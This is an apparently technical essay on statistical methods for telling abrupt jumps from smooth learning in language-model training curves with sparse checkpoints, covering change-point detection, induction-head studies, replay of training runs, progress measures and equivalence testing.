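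In a very short series, a whole rise can fall between two checkpoints, and a jump and a narrow logistic curve then fit the scores equally well. The jump still has the better (lower) BIC because it has no width parameter. The difference is ln n, or 2.3 with ten checkpoints, and comes entirely from BIC's penalty for extra parameters.

### Methods that allow for drift

Romano, Rigaill and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, developed a method called DeCAFS for data in which the level wanders between jumps. It models the score at checkpoint t as

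score(t) = level(t) + noise(t)

level(t) = level(t − 1) + drift(t) + jump(t)

noise(t) = φ × noise(t − 1) + new noise(t)

The drift is a small random move at every checkpoint, the jump is zero except at change points, and φ is the share of the noise that carries over from one checkpoint to the next. DeCAFS finds the history with the lowest total penalty. This total is the sum of each drift squared divided by the drift variance, each new piece of noise squared divided by the noise variance, and a fixed penalty β for each jump. A move therefore counts as a jump when it is larger than √β times the standard deviation of the drift. With the common choice of β = 2 ln n and Pythia's 154 checkpoints, that threshold is about 3.2 standard deviations.

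To separate drift from noise, DeCAFS compares scores that are one, two, three or more checkpoints apart. Drift accumulates, so the spread it adds to the differences keeps growing with distance, while the spread from noise levels off. Romano and colleagues used distances of up to 15 checkpoints in their simulations. A doubling grid over Pythia's run has only 18 checkpoints, which is far too few for this.

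DeCAFS has other weaknesses on training curves. Romano and colleagues warn that strong drift is hard to distinguish from a constant level with highly autocorrelated noise. In one simulation, the level followed a slow wave with no jumps. DeCAFS treated the wave as autocorrelated noise in about half of the cases, which led to more false alarms. Steady learning may be even harder to handle, because DeCAFS estimates drift from how widely the differences vary around their median, and on a steady climb they are all about the same size. The estimated drift would be close to zero, and DeCAFS could split the climb into steps. Subtracting a fitted trend first would help. DeCAFS also assumes equal gaps between checkpoints, so on an uneven grid a researcher would have to let the drift variance grow with the gap.

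Fearnhead and Liu (2009), in *Efficient Bayesian Analysis of Multiple Changepoint Models with Dependence across Segments*, fit a chain of short quadratic curves, so the score can bend within a segment. Between segments, the curve can either stay continuous and change shape or jump to a new level, and the method assigns these two options equal prior probability. It works through the observations in order, updating the probability of every possible position for the latest change point, then draws complete histories of change points at random from the result. The share of histories with a jump near a given time estimates the probability of a discontinuity there.

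Both papers use the same set of about 4,000 measurements, taken by a probe lowered down a borehole. The signal jumps where one layer of rock meets another, but it also wanders within each layer. When Fearnhead and Liu allowed only discontinuous change points, they found 30 on average, but only a little over half as many when they also allowed continuous ones. Romano and colleagues found that a standard method reported far too many changes, and that raising its penalty helped but didn't solve the problem. Nobody knows the true number of layers, but the comparison shows that the number of jumps found can depend heavily on what else the model allows.

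Fearnhead and Liu also measured how large a jump has to be to be detected. They added a jump to a smooth curve and varied its size and the number of observations. With 200 observations or more, the average probability of a discontinuity generally passed 50% once the jump was over three times the standard deviation of the noise. With 800 observations, a jump of twice the standard deviation was enough. Jumps were hardest to detect where the curve was already rising fastest, which is where one might expect them in a learning curve. Pythia's full set of 154 checkpoints is smaller than all but the smallest of these samples, which had 100 observations.

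With sparse checkpoints, this method will usually label a rise that falls inside one gap as discontinuous, whatever its true shape. A continuous curve would need a bend at each end of the gap, so a single break is a simpler explanation. Allowing both bends and breaks helps only when some scores come from partway through the rise.

### Change points reported in training runs

Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, applied both CUSUM and ruptures to one training run. They trained a small model of Meta's OPT design on 100 million words, then tested it on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 types of sentence pair, each pair having one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. For each type, they tracked the gap in surprisal (how improbable a sentence is under the model) between the two kinds of sentence, and tried to date when it opened. Their checkpoints were irregularly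 spaced, closer together at the start than at the end (steps 100, 350, 1,250 and so on, up to 30,800).

Their version of CUSUM is the plain difference between the average after each checkpoint and the average before it. The standard statistic multiplies this difference by k(n − k)/n, which gives less weight to splits near either end, where one of the averages depends on only a few checkpoints. Without this weighting, a straight line with evenly spaced checkpoints gives the same result at every split, so noise alone determines the estimated date of the change. Noise also has the most influence near the ends. With 30 checkpoints, the difference is twice as variable for a split after the second checkpoint as for one in the middle.

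The published dates largely fit this prediction. Of the 67 CUSUM dates, 33 are at or before step 1,250 and 19 are at or after step 20,000. All 67 dates from ruptures fall between steps 3,450 and 9,750, a range that contains only three of the CUSUM dates. The ruptures dates take just five distinct values, perhaps because the library by default tries only every fifth data point as a break.

Manna and colleagues conclude that grammatical structure forms in a critical phase that ends around steps 5,000 to 7,000. For sentence types that the model got right early on, only two of the 34 CUSUM dates lie between steps 3,050 and 20,000, so almost none are near the average of 7,351, which seems to agree with that conclusion. They chose CUSUM as their main method because it separated the learning categories more clearly, which is a risky reason when that separation is one of the results. They had also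 defined the categories from the same curves, so a late date for the "late" category partly follows from how they defined it.

Another complication is that the learning-rate warm-up was set to last 32,000 steps, longer than the period Manna and colleagues analysed. If the warm-up was linear, as is usual, the first 6,000 steps contributed only about 4% of the cumulative learning rate up to step 30,800. A curve that bends at step 6,000 could therefore look quite different when plotted against cumulative learning rate. The sizes of the attention weights in different layers began to diverge around steps 4,000 to 6,000, which is some separate evidence for a change at about that time. But they tested no smooth alternative, and the only alternative to a change point in ruptures was no change. Their main finding, that the model preferred the wrong sentences in about a third of the categories, often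 from early on, doesn't depend on any of these dates.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, divided training into stages using the local learning coefficient, which is low when many small changes to a network's weights leave its loss almost unchanged. More precisely, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the current loss shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks, where λ is the coefficient. The researchers estimated the coefficient at checkpoints throughout training, smoothed the curve with a Gaussian process, and placed a stage boundary wherever the smoothed curve levelled off.

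For a language model with about 3 million parameters, this method put boundaries at about steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000. Hoogland and colleagues say that the boundaries depend on the intervals between checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance for counting a slope as flat, and whether they measure the slope against t or log t. A peak or trough has a slope of zero on either axis, so a stage in which the coefficient falls after rising, such as the third, appears on both. A slowdown may appear on only one. Measured against log t, the same slope per step is about 19 times steeper at step 17,000 than at step 900, so it is less likely to count as flat.

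Hoogland and colleagues used the Gaussian process only for smoothing and did not test a smooth alternative without stages. Other evidence supports the early boundaries. The first four stages appeared in all five runs with different seeds, and several independent measurements changed along with them. For example, at about step 900 the model came closest to predicting each token from the previous one alone, and induction heads formed during the fourth stage. The last stage split in two in three of the five runs, but Hoogland and colleagues drew no conclusions from this because the late estimates were noisy. This evidence does not show that the stages were abrupt. The boundaries are pauses between periods of change, and the fourth stage lasted 8,500 steps.

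In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Noah Hong and Tao Hong trained a 3.6-million-parameter character-level model on Shakespeare. They reported sharp turns, which they call cusps, in several statistics at epochs 230 to 250 of a 600-epoch run. They identified the cusps from curves averaged over five seeds, and did not report a change-point test or a smooth fit for comparison.

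For one of their main statistics, Hong and Hong cut the model's output into windows of 21 words and counted the correct words (those found in the training text) and the incorrect words in each window. They then divided the variance of each count by its mean. This ratio is 1 for events that occur at random at a constant rate, and lower for more regular events. The ratio for correct words fell from near 1 to well below 1, while the ratio for incorrect words rose from well below 1 to near 1. They interpret these opposite changes as a sign of reorganisation.

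Smooth learning would also make the two ratios swap values. Every word is either correct or incorrect, so the two counts in a window always add up to 21. If each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the ratio is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. As p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the ratio for correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the ratio for incorrect words rises from 0.1 to 0.9, whether the change takes ten epochs or all 600.

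This doesn't explain the cusp, a brief return of the correct-word ratio towards 1. A temporary fall in p would explain it, and the variety of incorrect words peaked near epoch 250. Hong and Hong argue that simultaneous cusps in several statistics rule out an artefact. But all of these statistics come from the same generated text, so a single dip in accuracy could affect them together. Other changes took longer. The number of different correct words grew fastest from epoch 250 to 400, a quarter of the run.

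### A fair comparison: the vocabulary spurt

Developmental psychologists had a similar dispute about how children learn words. In the classic account, learning suddenly speeds up at about 18 months, when a child knows around 50 words, and several theories attributed this "vocabulary spurt" to a major change in the child's thinking. Ganger and Brent (2004) pointed out that a gradually increasing rate would also produce a steeply rising curve. They defined a spurt as a switch from a slow stage of learning to a sustained faster one. *Parental Report via a Mobile App in the Context of Early Language*, a later study protocol, uses largely the same definition.

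Ganger and Brent fitted a logistic curve and a quadratic to the rate of word learning in each of 38 children. The logistic has a slow stage, a fast stage and a transition between them, while the quadratic can speed up but has no separate stages. The logistic fitted better for only five children. Adolph and colleagues observe that if most children don't have a vocabulary spurt, theories that explain it by a sudden change in ability become unnecessary.

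This is a much fairer test than comparing a break with a flat line, because both curves allow for improvement. A quadratic and a logistic that starts from zero each have three parameters, so neither can fit better just by having more of them. Fitting each child separately also avoids averaging across children, which can make abrupt changes look gradual.

A logistic curve can be very wide, so a better logistic fit shows two stages but doesn't show that the switch between them was fast. A better quadratic fit doesn't rule out a short burst between two observations. A quadratic is also only one smooth shape, and it may fit badly for reasons unrelated to jumps. For a neural network, it would be better to compare a jump with several smooth curves whose transition widths have a stated minimum.

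### A procedure for sparse checkpoints

Before looking at the scores, the researcher should fix the size and window of the jump to look for, the minimum width of the smooth curves to compare it with, and the time variable. Steps are the natural choice if she is concerned with how many steps pass between evaluations, but cumulative learning rate may be better if part of the run falls within the warm-up. She should fit every curve to the checkpoints' actual values on the chosen variable, not to their order.

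She then fits a jump, a straight line, a logistic curve of at least the minimum width and, if there are enough checkpoints, a slowly varying Gaussian process. It's useful to report every transition width that fits acceptably, not just the best one. For the logistic curve centred on step 10,500, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, any width from a single step to about 565 steps matches all four recorded scores to within 1.3 points. Reporting that range is more informative than calling the transition "abrupt".

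The researcher next estimates how often the whole procedure would report a jump if learning had been smooth. She takes the best-fitting smooth curve and calculates its score at each real checkpoint. She adds noise with the size and autocorrelation she has measured, then simulates answers to as many questions as the real test had. She repeats the full analysis on the simulated scores, including the search for the break and any choice between metrics. She does this 1,000 times and estimates the false-alarm rate as the share of simulations that produced a jump. If the true rate is 5%, this estimate will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of it.

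The simulations also provide a p-value that accounts for the search. Suppose the jump model beats the best smooth model by 6 BIC points in the real data. If 300 of the 1,000 simulated smooth curves give the jump model an advantage at least that large, the p-value is about 0.30 and the evidence for a jump is weak, even if the standard tables give a smaller p-value.

The midpoint of the simulated rise should vary between simulations, because nobody knows where the real midpoint fell between checkpoints. Varying it can reveal a problem that no choice of test will fix. A 1,000-step grid misses a smooth 300-step rise 70% of the time, so any method that reports a jump whenever no checkpoint has an intermediate score will have a false-alarm rate of at least 70% on such rises. For a rise of the same length at step 50,000 on a doubling grid, the rate would be at least 99%.

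The detection rate can be estimated by running the test on simulated learning curves that contain a jump of the stated size, with the same checkpoint grid and noise. It should be reported alongside the false-alarm rate, because a researcher who never reports a jump has a false-alarm rate of zero. If the detection rate is only 20%, failing to find a change point is very weak evidence that the model did not jump. Even with a high detection rate, claiming that no jump occurred requires testing whether any jump is smaller than a margin fixed in advance.

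## Going back for denser checkpoints and internal measurements

When a whole rise in performance falls between two checkpoints, Adolph and colleagues recommend a denser second pass. A researcher restarts training from the last checkpoint before the rise, saves far more often, and stops at the next original checkpoint. If a Pythia model improves between steps 1,000 and 2,000, retraining over that gap and saving every 10 steps adds 99 checkpoints and uses 0.7% of the original training compute. Saving that often throughout the run would produce about 14,300 checkpoints.

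Storage is a bigger obstacle for large models. For the 152-gigabyte model that takes 50 minutes to save, just writing those 99 checkpoints would take more than three days. Researchers can instead run the tests during training and keep only the scores. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in one experiment in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, testing 160-million-parameter models every ten steps. But researchers then have to choose their tests beforehand, because they can't run new ones on weights they didn't save.

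A second pass also can't help with a skill that appears and vanishes within one gap, because the coarse first pass gives no sign of where to look.

### Repeating the original run exactly

The new checkpoints belong to the original run only if the replay repeats it exactly. An exact replay requires the same weights, optimizer state (such as running averages of past gradients), batches in the same order, random numbers and learning-rate schedule. Many public checkpoints contain only the weights.

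Even with all of these, rounding can make the replay diverge from the original run. In the 32-bit format that many training programs use, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 when added from left to right, because rounding removes the 1. Subtracting first gives 1. In a large run, thousands of processors add up their gradients, and the order of addition can depend on how many there are and which finishes first. The differences start tiny and grow as training continues. New hardware or software can change the rounding too. The original run is also harder to replay if the training program repeated or skipped batches after a crash, or if engineers changed the learning rate by hand during the run.

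The researcher can check the replay at the next original checkpoint by comparing hashes of the replayed and original weights at step 2,000. A hash is a short string computed from a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. If the two hashes match, the replayed checkpoints in between are almost certainly the ones the original run passed through.

Matching scores are much weaker evidence that two runs are identical than bit-for-bit agreement is. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) warns that two runs that have drifted apart can still round to the same accuracy. Truong trained one-layer networks on addition modulo 97 and needed pairs of runs that differed only in one brief change to the training settings. Before measuring anything, Truong ran the unchanged version twice from each of three checkpoints and required the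 weights, optimizer state and raw outputs to agree bit for bit.

A replay that fails this check is a new run that shares its early history with the original. It still shows how fast the rise can be from that starting point, but the rise may start earlier or later, so the researcher should keep saving frequent checkpoints past the next original one. Resuming just before the rise is usually better than retraining from scratch. Truong cites work by Kwok and others in which small changes to the weights mattered a great deal early in training and much less later. If exact replay is impossible, it makes sense to resume several times with different batch orders and report the range of transition widths.

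### Induction heads on finer grids

Olsson and colleagues placed the formation of induction heads at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Pythia models train on 2.1 million tokens per step, so this range corresponds to about steps 1,200 to 2,400, where the only public checkpoint is step 2,000.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, found this grid too coarse and retrained Pythia-14M from scratch, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. They used the same text in a different order and on different hardware, so theirs is a new run. They gave the model sequences of random tokens whose second half repeats the first, and tracked two quantities, the induction score and influence. The induction score measures how strongly a head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. Influence measures how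 strongly the losses on two tokens rise and fall together when the researchers make small random changes to the weights.

The induction score began to rise just before the influence between repeated tokens did. That influence then rose sharply, peaked and levelled off. The influence between non-repeated tokens stayed low, so the change didn't affect all tokens. A 1,000-step rise would contain about ten of these checkpoints, so a sudden rise here is much better evidence of fast learning than one in the public checkpoints.

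The test text also matters. When measured on ordinary text across the same model's public checkpoints, the influence between tokens that complete a repeated pattern began to change at about step 128 and kept strengthening for about 30,000 steps.

Lee and colleagues also trained a model with 3 million parameters and described its induction heads as emerging gradually. The heads formed at around step 7,000, and the score peaked at about step 9,000. The researchers then repeated the run with the same initial weights and data order, but for 500 steps they quadrupled the weight of the loss on tokens that complete a repeated pattern. Starting this at step 4,000 or 5,000 made the heads form sooner, as early as step 5,000, while starting it at step 0 or 1,000 delayed them or prevented stable ones from forming. The model was apparently becoming ready to learn the skill well before this was visible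 in its score, although there was only one run for each window.

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) retrained four sizes of Pythia with the official settings, data order and random seeds, saving checkpoints often. They counted an induction head as forming from when its score rises above the noise floor of about 0.1 until it levels off at 0.4 to 0.5. For each model, they chose a range of training steps that covers this period.

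| Model | Steps covered | Tokens read by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 1,000–1,999 | 4.2 billion |
| Pythia-31M | 0–1,199 | 2.5 billion |
| Pythia-70M | 0–999 | 2.1 billion |
| Pythia-160M | 0–799 | 1.7 billion |

These ranges are upper limits on how long formation took. In the 14M model it took at most 1,000 steps, and the researchers call steps 1,400 to 1,500 its emergence window, so the steepest part may have been much shorter. On the public grid, the whole rise would appear as a single jump between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The other three ranges start at step 0, so they mainly show how early the heads had formed. They also don't all end at the same stage of formation. The main head's score at the end of the range was only 0.30 in the 70M model, compared with 0.51 in the 160M model.

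Chen, Luo and Pan also looked for training data that might have triggered the rise. They estimated how much each training sample strengthened the induction head in the 14M model and found that the most helpful ones, often repetitive text such as LaTeX or XML, were spread evenly across the period. Helpful samples from well before or well after steps 1,400 to 1,500 also worked when the researchers swapped them into that window. The score kept rising even when they blocked learning from 95% of the samples in the window. They conclude that the sharp rise came from steady accumulation. These results are good evidence that no special batch of data triggered the rise, but weaker evidence that the network's internals changed steadily, since a network can respond abruptly to a steady supply of data.

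Even a fairly fine set of checkpoints can fail to show the order of events. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, tracked previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one and supply information that induction heads use. At 22 log-spaced checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, Li compared the behaviour of the main previous-token head with a mathematical signature in its weights. In both models, the behaviour score rose from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000. Between the same two checkpoints, the head's signature went from one of the weakest in the model to one of the strongest. Li concluded that neither change came before the other at this resolution. Pythia has no public checkpoint between those steps, so finding the order would require replaying the 488 training steps between them.

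A thresholded metric can also make simultaneous changes appear to happen one after the other. Aoyama and colleagues found that a model's accuracy at completing repeated patterns rose slightly later than its induction score, while the average rank of the correct token improved at about the same time as the score. Accuracy doesn't change when the correct token climbs from last place among 50,257 to second, so some of the delay probably comes from the metric.

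### What "abrupt" means when the gap is 1,000 steps

Baherwani and colleagues did more than most to determine when individual abilities appear. They used the public checkpoints of Pythia models from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size, and tested each ability with a single prompt. In the copying task, the model reads a string, then the same string without its last token, and must supply that token. The other tasks were completing a word that appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two named people receives something. They counted a model as having an ability if the correct token was its most probable answer at the final checkpoint.

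They found the onset by binary search. They tested a checkpoint in the middle of the run, kept the half in which the answer changed from wrong to right, and repeated this until two neighbouring checkpoints were left. This takes about eight evaluations instead of 154. It can miss the true onset if a model gains an ability, loses it and gains it again, but they report checking that models kept each ability after gaining it. They took the midpoint of the last two checkpoints as the onset, so their estimate can be off by up to 500 steps for onsets after step 1,000.

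All ten runs learned to copy at the two largest sizes, while some smaller models never did. The onset of copying varied a lot between seeds, though larger models learned earlier on average. In the individual runs plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Probability is a continuous metric, so the jump didn't come from a pass/fail threshold.

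These neighbouring checkpoints are usually 1,000 steps apart, so "abrupt" here means a large rise within 1,000 steps, and the checkpoints don't show how much narrower the rise might be. With 50 models and four tasks, one could still estimate the average width from the share of rises in which a checkpoint recorded a probability partway up.

The leap was also measured on a single prompt. Baherwani and colleagues used one prompt per task partly because different prompts for the same task had different onsets, so an average over many prompts would rise more slowly.

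To see what had changed in the gap, they took attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, from the first checkpoint that succeeded and inserted them into the checkpoint before it, without changing that checkpoint's weights. They tried one head at a time, kept the 16 that most raised the probability of the right answer, and then inserted the patterns from those 16 together. This recovered most of the missing performance, which suggests that the earlier checkpoint could already use the right information once its heads attended to the right tokens, and that some of the learning had happened before the visible leap.

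The result is less surprising for tasks in which the attention pattern nearly determines the answer. In the copying task, a head that attends to the right earlier token has already located the answer, and the rest of the network only has to repeat it. Choosing the 16 heads on the same prompt used to measure their effect also tends to exaggerate that effect. It would be better to choose them on some prompts and test them on others. This is somewhat less of a concern in the 410M models, where the top heads for different copying prompts overlapped almost five times as much as randomly chosen heads would. The transplant also can't show how quickly the patterns formed, because it uses only the checkpoints at the two ends of the gap.

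An experiment on a small transformer gives more direct evidence that attention was the obstacle. Each output depended on a few of 16 input bits, which the network had to learn to identify. Its loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly. When Baherwani and colleagues nudged its attention towards the right bits from the start, it learned smoothly. On a harder version of the task, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the nudge but finished in under 1,000 with it.

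Checkpoints can be much further apart in studies of larger models. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) examined about ten log-spaced checkpoints from each of three models with roughly a billion active parameters. One measure was the share of heads that act as attention sinks, meaning they attend mostly to the first token, whatever it is. In OLMo 1B, this share rose from 7% at step 56,000 to 70% at step 126,000. Xu calls this rise a sharp phase transition but describes the one in Pythia 1B as a gradual ramp.

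Per step, however, Pythia 1B's rise was faster than OLMo's. In Xu's counts, Pythia 1B rose from 11% to 30% between steps 3,000 and 10,000, or about 2.7 points per 1,000 steps. OLMo averaged 0.9 points per 1,000 steps, and both models trained on about 2.1 million tokens per step. OLMo's rise looks sharper because it covers less of a logarithmic axis. Its share may have jumped within that 70,000-step gap, but these checkpoints are too far apart to show whether it did. Aoyama and colleagues note that OLMo models come with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so measuring the gap more closely might not require retraining.

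Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, describes a similar pattern more cautiously. Retrieval heads copy a fact from far back in a long text, such as a passphrase hidden in a book. Bayram counted them at 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, about 20,000 steps apart on average. The count stayed near 100 until step 480,000, then rose about 3.5-fold to between 300 and 449. Bayram calls this "phase-transition-like" purely as a description, and warns that the pattern comes from one run and may depend on that run's optimizer, data and learning-rate schedule. The average size of the weights that form attention queries fell as the count rose, with a correlation of −0.75. Bayram draws no conclusion about which came first, because two series that both drift over time often correlate.

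That caution is justified because the count is fragile. A head counts only if its score exceeds 0.1, so many heads just below the cut-off could cross it together after a small improvement. The count also fell to 112 at about step 700,000 before recovering. In other tests of the finished model, Bayram found only 81 to 95 retrieval heads, which suggests the number depends heavily on the test settings, later training, or both.

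### Progress measures

A progress measure is a quantity computed from a model's internals or outputs that changes before the headline score does. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the standard example in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 and worked out how the trained network computed its answers. The network represented each number as angles on several circles, added the angles and used the sums to find the answer. It relied on only five circles, each corresponding to a different frequency.

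They used these frequencies to define two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are left in the output, so it measures how well the general method works without the memorised answers. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on the general method. In their main example, the network had memorised its training examples by about step 1,400. Over roughly the next 8,000 steps, until about step 9,400, its loss on unseen examples stayed high while restricted loss fell and excluded loss rose. The loss on unseen examples dropped between then and about step 14,000.

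Nobody could have calculated these two measures during that run, because they depend on five frequencies that the researchers found by studying the finished network. A network trained from another seed would generally use different frequencies. To get a warning during training, a researcher could track how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, without specifying which ones in advance. She would still need to know beforehand that the network was likely to use frequencies to solve the task.

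Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, used a measure that requires less hindsight. Their networks learned sparse parity, in which the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of certain bits are 1, and the network isn't told which bits matter. Accuracy stays near 50% for a long time and then rises quickly. They showed that the weights for the relevant bits grow throughout the plateau, because training pushes slightly harder on those weights from the start. So the network isn't just guessing at random among the possible sets of bits, which number 19,600 when 3 bits out of 50 matter. Their measure is the largest change in any single weight since training began. Computing it doesn't require knowing the relevant bits, and it follows from a theory of how the network learns, so someone else could commit to it before training.

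Choosing the internal measure in advance is important for the same reason as with metrics. A network has so many internal quantities that some will change shortly before a jump by coincidence. A useful measure must also not show the same change when no jump follows, and researchers can't check this by studying only the skills that appeared.

Xu reports one possible warning sign, the number of directions over which a head's output spreads. In every induction head Xu sampled, this number was elevated at or before the first checkpoint where the head passed the test for induction. But "at or before" includes ties, which are common with only ten checkpoints, and Xu sampled heads already known to be induction heads at the end of training. Xu also found that, of all the heads that passed the test either when the ability first formed or at the end of training, only about a third passed at both points.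 A measure based on the final heads can therefore miss many of the heads that performed induction when the ability first formed.

Before downloading any checkpoints, Li decided to test whether the signature in the weights could identify the main previous-token head before it formed. The signature didn't identify the head in advance. At step 512, when the head's behaviour had already partly developed, the head ranked around the third or fourth percentile on the signature. Someone who looked only at checkpoints from step 1,000 onwards would have seen the head near the top and might have mistaken the signature for an early marker.

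Even a measure that works within one run may not work in the next. Truong computed 15 internal descriptors of checkpoints from modular-addition runs, such as how spread out their weights and activations were. Within a run, these helped predict how a checkpoint would respond to a brief increase in weight decay, beyond what its loss and weight size could. Truong then used the descriptors to match checkpoints from different runs that would respond alike. They seemed to do this 16.1% better than loss and weight size, but 30% of placebo versions did at least as well. Truong tested responses to a training change rather than jumps, but the result is a reason to doubt that an alarm level set on one run will suit another.

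A fair test would fix the measure, the alarm level and the required lead time, then apply them to new runs and count both missed jumps and false alarms. The lead time should be longer than the gap between evaluations, or the alarm and the jump may show up at the same checkpoint.

### Predicting when induction heads form

For induction heads, the training settings alone give some warning. Aoyama and colleagues fitted this formula for the step at which they begin to form:

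onset step = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. For Pythia, with B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, the formula gives about step 390. This is compatible with the retrained 160M model, whose main induction head scored about 0.5 by around step 800. In the retrained 14M model, the rise began only at about step 1,000, though that model is smaller than any the formula was fitted to. Saving checkpoints densely from perhaps step 200 to step 2,000 would be a safer way to catch the heads forming in a new run than saving them densely only around step 390.

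The researchers also varied the share of training passages that contain a repeated pair of tokens, holding batch size and sequence length fixed. More repetition made the induction score rise more steeply but didn't significantly change the onset. They tried only a few levels of repetition, so they could have missed a moderate change in onset. The result still suggests that how abruptly a skill appears depends partly on how often the training data requires it.

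Data statistics were better at predicting whether the heads form at all. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text and varied two quantities. Frequency, F, is the share of tokens that have appeared earlier in the passage with a different token after them. Reliability, R, is how often the same token follows again. The boundary between models that formed strong induction heads and those that didn't was roughly

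R = 0.156 × F^(−0.378)

The same token has to follow about 37% of the time if 10% of tokens are repeats of this kind, and about 89% of the time if only 1% are. A developer could measure both quantities before training, but the boundary comes from 64-token passages and may differ for longer ones.

Together, these results make a fast event fairly predictable, but the researchers already knew which skill to look for and had watched it form in many runs that took little compute. If only the largest models acquire a skill, there may be no earlier runs to fit such a formula to.

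## Showing that no jump occurred

Suppose a researcher scores 20 checkpoints on 1,000 questions each, using different questions at each checkpoint, and the largest rise between neighbouring checkpoints is 6 points. At about 50% accuracy, the standard error of a difference is 2.2 points. After a Bonferroni correction for 19 intervals, a rise has to exceed about 6.6 points to be significant, so she finds no jump. But she would miss a real 6-point jump about 60% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that no jump occurred.

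Economists have the same problem when they estimate a policy's effect by comparing a group it affected with one it didn't. They assume that the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. To check this, they usually look for a difference in trends before the policy and go ahead if they find none. Dette and Schumann (2023), in *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation*, object that weak data make this check easier to pass, since a small study can miss a large difference. A large study can also fail the check because of a trivial difference.

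### Reversing the burden of proof

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption. Its null hypothesis is that a jump of at least δ occurred, where δ is the equivalence margin, the jump size fixed in advance below which a change counts as harmless:

H₀: largest rise ≥ δ  against  H₁: largest rise < δ

The researcher can claim that no such jump occurred only if she rejects H₀. If she tests at the 5% level and such a jump did occur, she has at most a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it didn't.

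*Multiple testing* (2026) gives an example from food safety, where a grower wants to show that a new potato contains about as much of some molecule as an existing one. This takes two one-sided tests, one to rule out a concentration that is too high and one to rule out one that is too low. A researcher worried only about upward jumps needs just the test that rules out a large rise.

For one interval, she rejects H₀ if the observed rise plus 1.64 standard errors is below δ. For 19 intervals, she can test each at the 5% level and claim that no jump occurred only if all 19 tests reject. Dette and Schumann describe this approach, called an intersection-union test, for the largest difference over several periods. It needs no correction for the number of intervals. If the model did jump by δ or more in some interval, she would wrongly claim that no jump occurred only if that interval's test rejected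 H₀, which happens at most 5% of the time. Adding intervals can only make the claim harder to establish.

In the example, the upper limit on the largest rise is 6 + 1.64 × 2.2, or 9.6 points. If the researcher wants a separate limit for each interval, with 95% confidence that all 19 are correct, she has to divide the 5% by 19. The highest limit is then 6 + 2.79 × 2.2, or about 12 points. So these data, which showed no significant jump, also can't rule out a jump of 9 points.

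More data makes an equivalence test easier to pass. Suppose the margin is 10 points and the true score rises by 3 points in each of the 19 intervals. With 1,000 questions per checkpoint, the run would pass less than a third of the time, but with 4,000 it would almost always pass. If the run instead had to show no significant change in any interval, more data would make it harder to pass. With 4,000 questions, at least one interval would almost certainly show a significant change, even though every rise is far below the margin.

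Dette and Schumann also offer tests of the average change, but these are unsuitable for ruling out a jump. If one of 19 intervals contains a 40-point jump and the rest are flat, the average rise is only 2.1 points per interval.

The margin is often hard to justify. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, recommend reporting the upper limit instead. A developer who can tolerate a 10-point jump and a regulator who can tolerate only 5 points can both use a limit of 9.6, whereas a pass at a margin of 10 helps only the developer. Critics object that an exact repeat of the study would rule out a jump of the reported size only half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that the limit is useful because it lies above the true value at least 95% of the time.

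This guarantee holds only if researchers choose the confidence level in advance, not if they calculate limits at 90%, 95% and 99% and then pick the most convenient one. Koobs and Koning avoid this problem by using e-values. An e-value measures the evidence against a hypothesis and averages at most 1 when the hypothesis is true, so a value of 20 is enough to reject the hypothesis at the 5% level. Limits based on e-values keep a guarantee, in a somewhat different form, even if the reader chooses the level afterwards. Researchers can also multiply independent e-values. If two teams score the same pair of checkpoints on separate questions, and each gets an e-value of 5 against a 10-point rise, their combined e-value is 25.

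Some cases are too close for any method to decide. *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?* (2026) studies when data can show which side of a threshold an effect lies on. With a standard error of 2.2 points, no analysis can reliably distinguish a true rise of 9 points from one of 11.

### From the checkpoints to the steps between them

The limits so far apply only to scores at checkpoints. To extend them to the steps in between, we can assume that the true score never falls. Let a and b be neighbouring checkpoints, and let u and v be two steps between them, with u before v. Then S(a) ≤ S(u) ≤ S(v) ≤ S(b), and therefore

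S(v) − S(u) ≤ S(b) − S(a)

A jump inside a gap can't exceed the rise across the whole gap, which in the example is at most 9.6 points. A jump that spans a checkpoint can include rises from the gaps on both sides. If neither gap shows a rise of more than 6 points, their combined observed rise is at most 12 points, so the jump could be at most 12 + 3.6, or 15.6 points.

Scoring the same questions at every checkpoint lowers these limits, and checkpoint noise raises them. The table assumes the largest observed rise is 6 points in every case.

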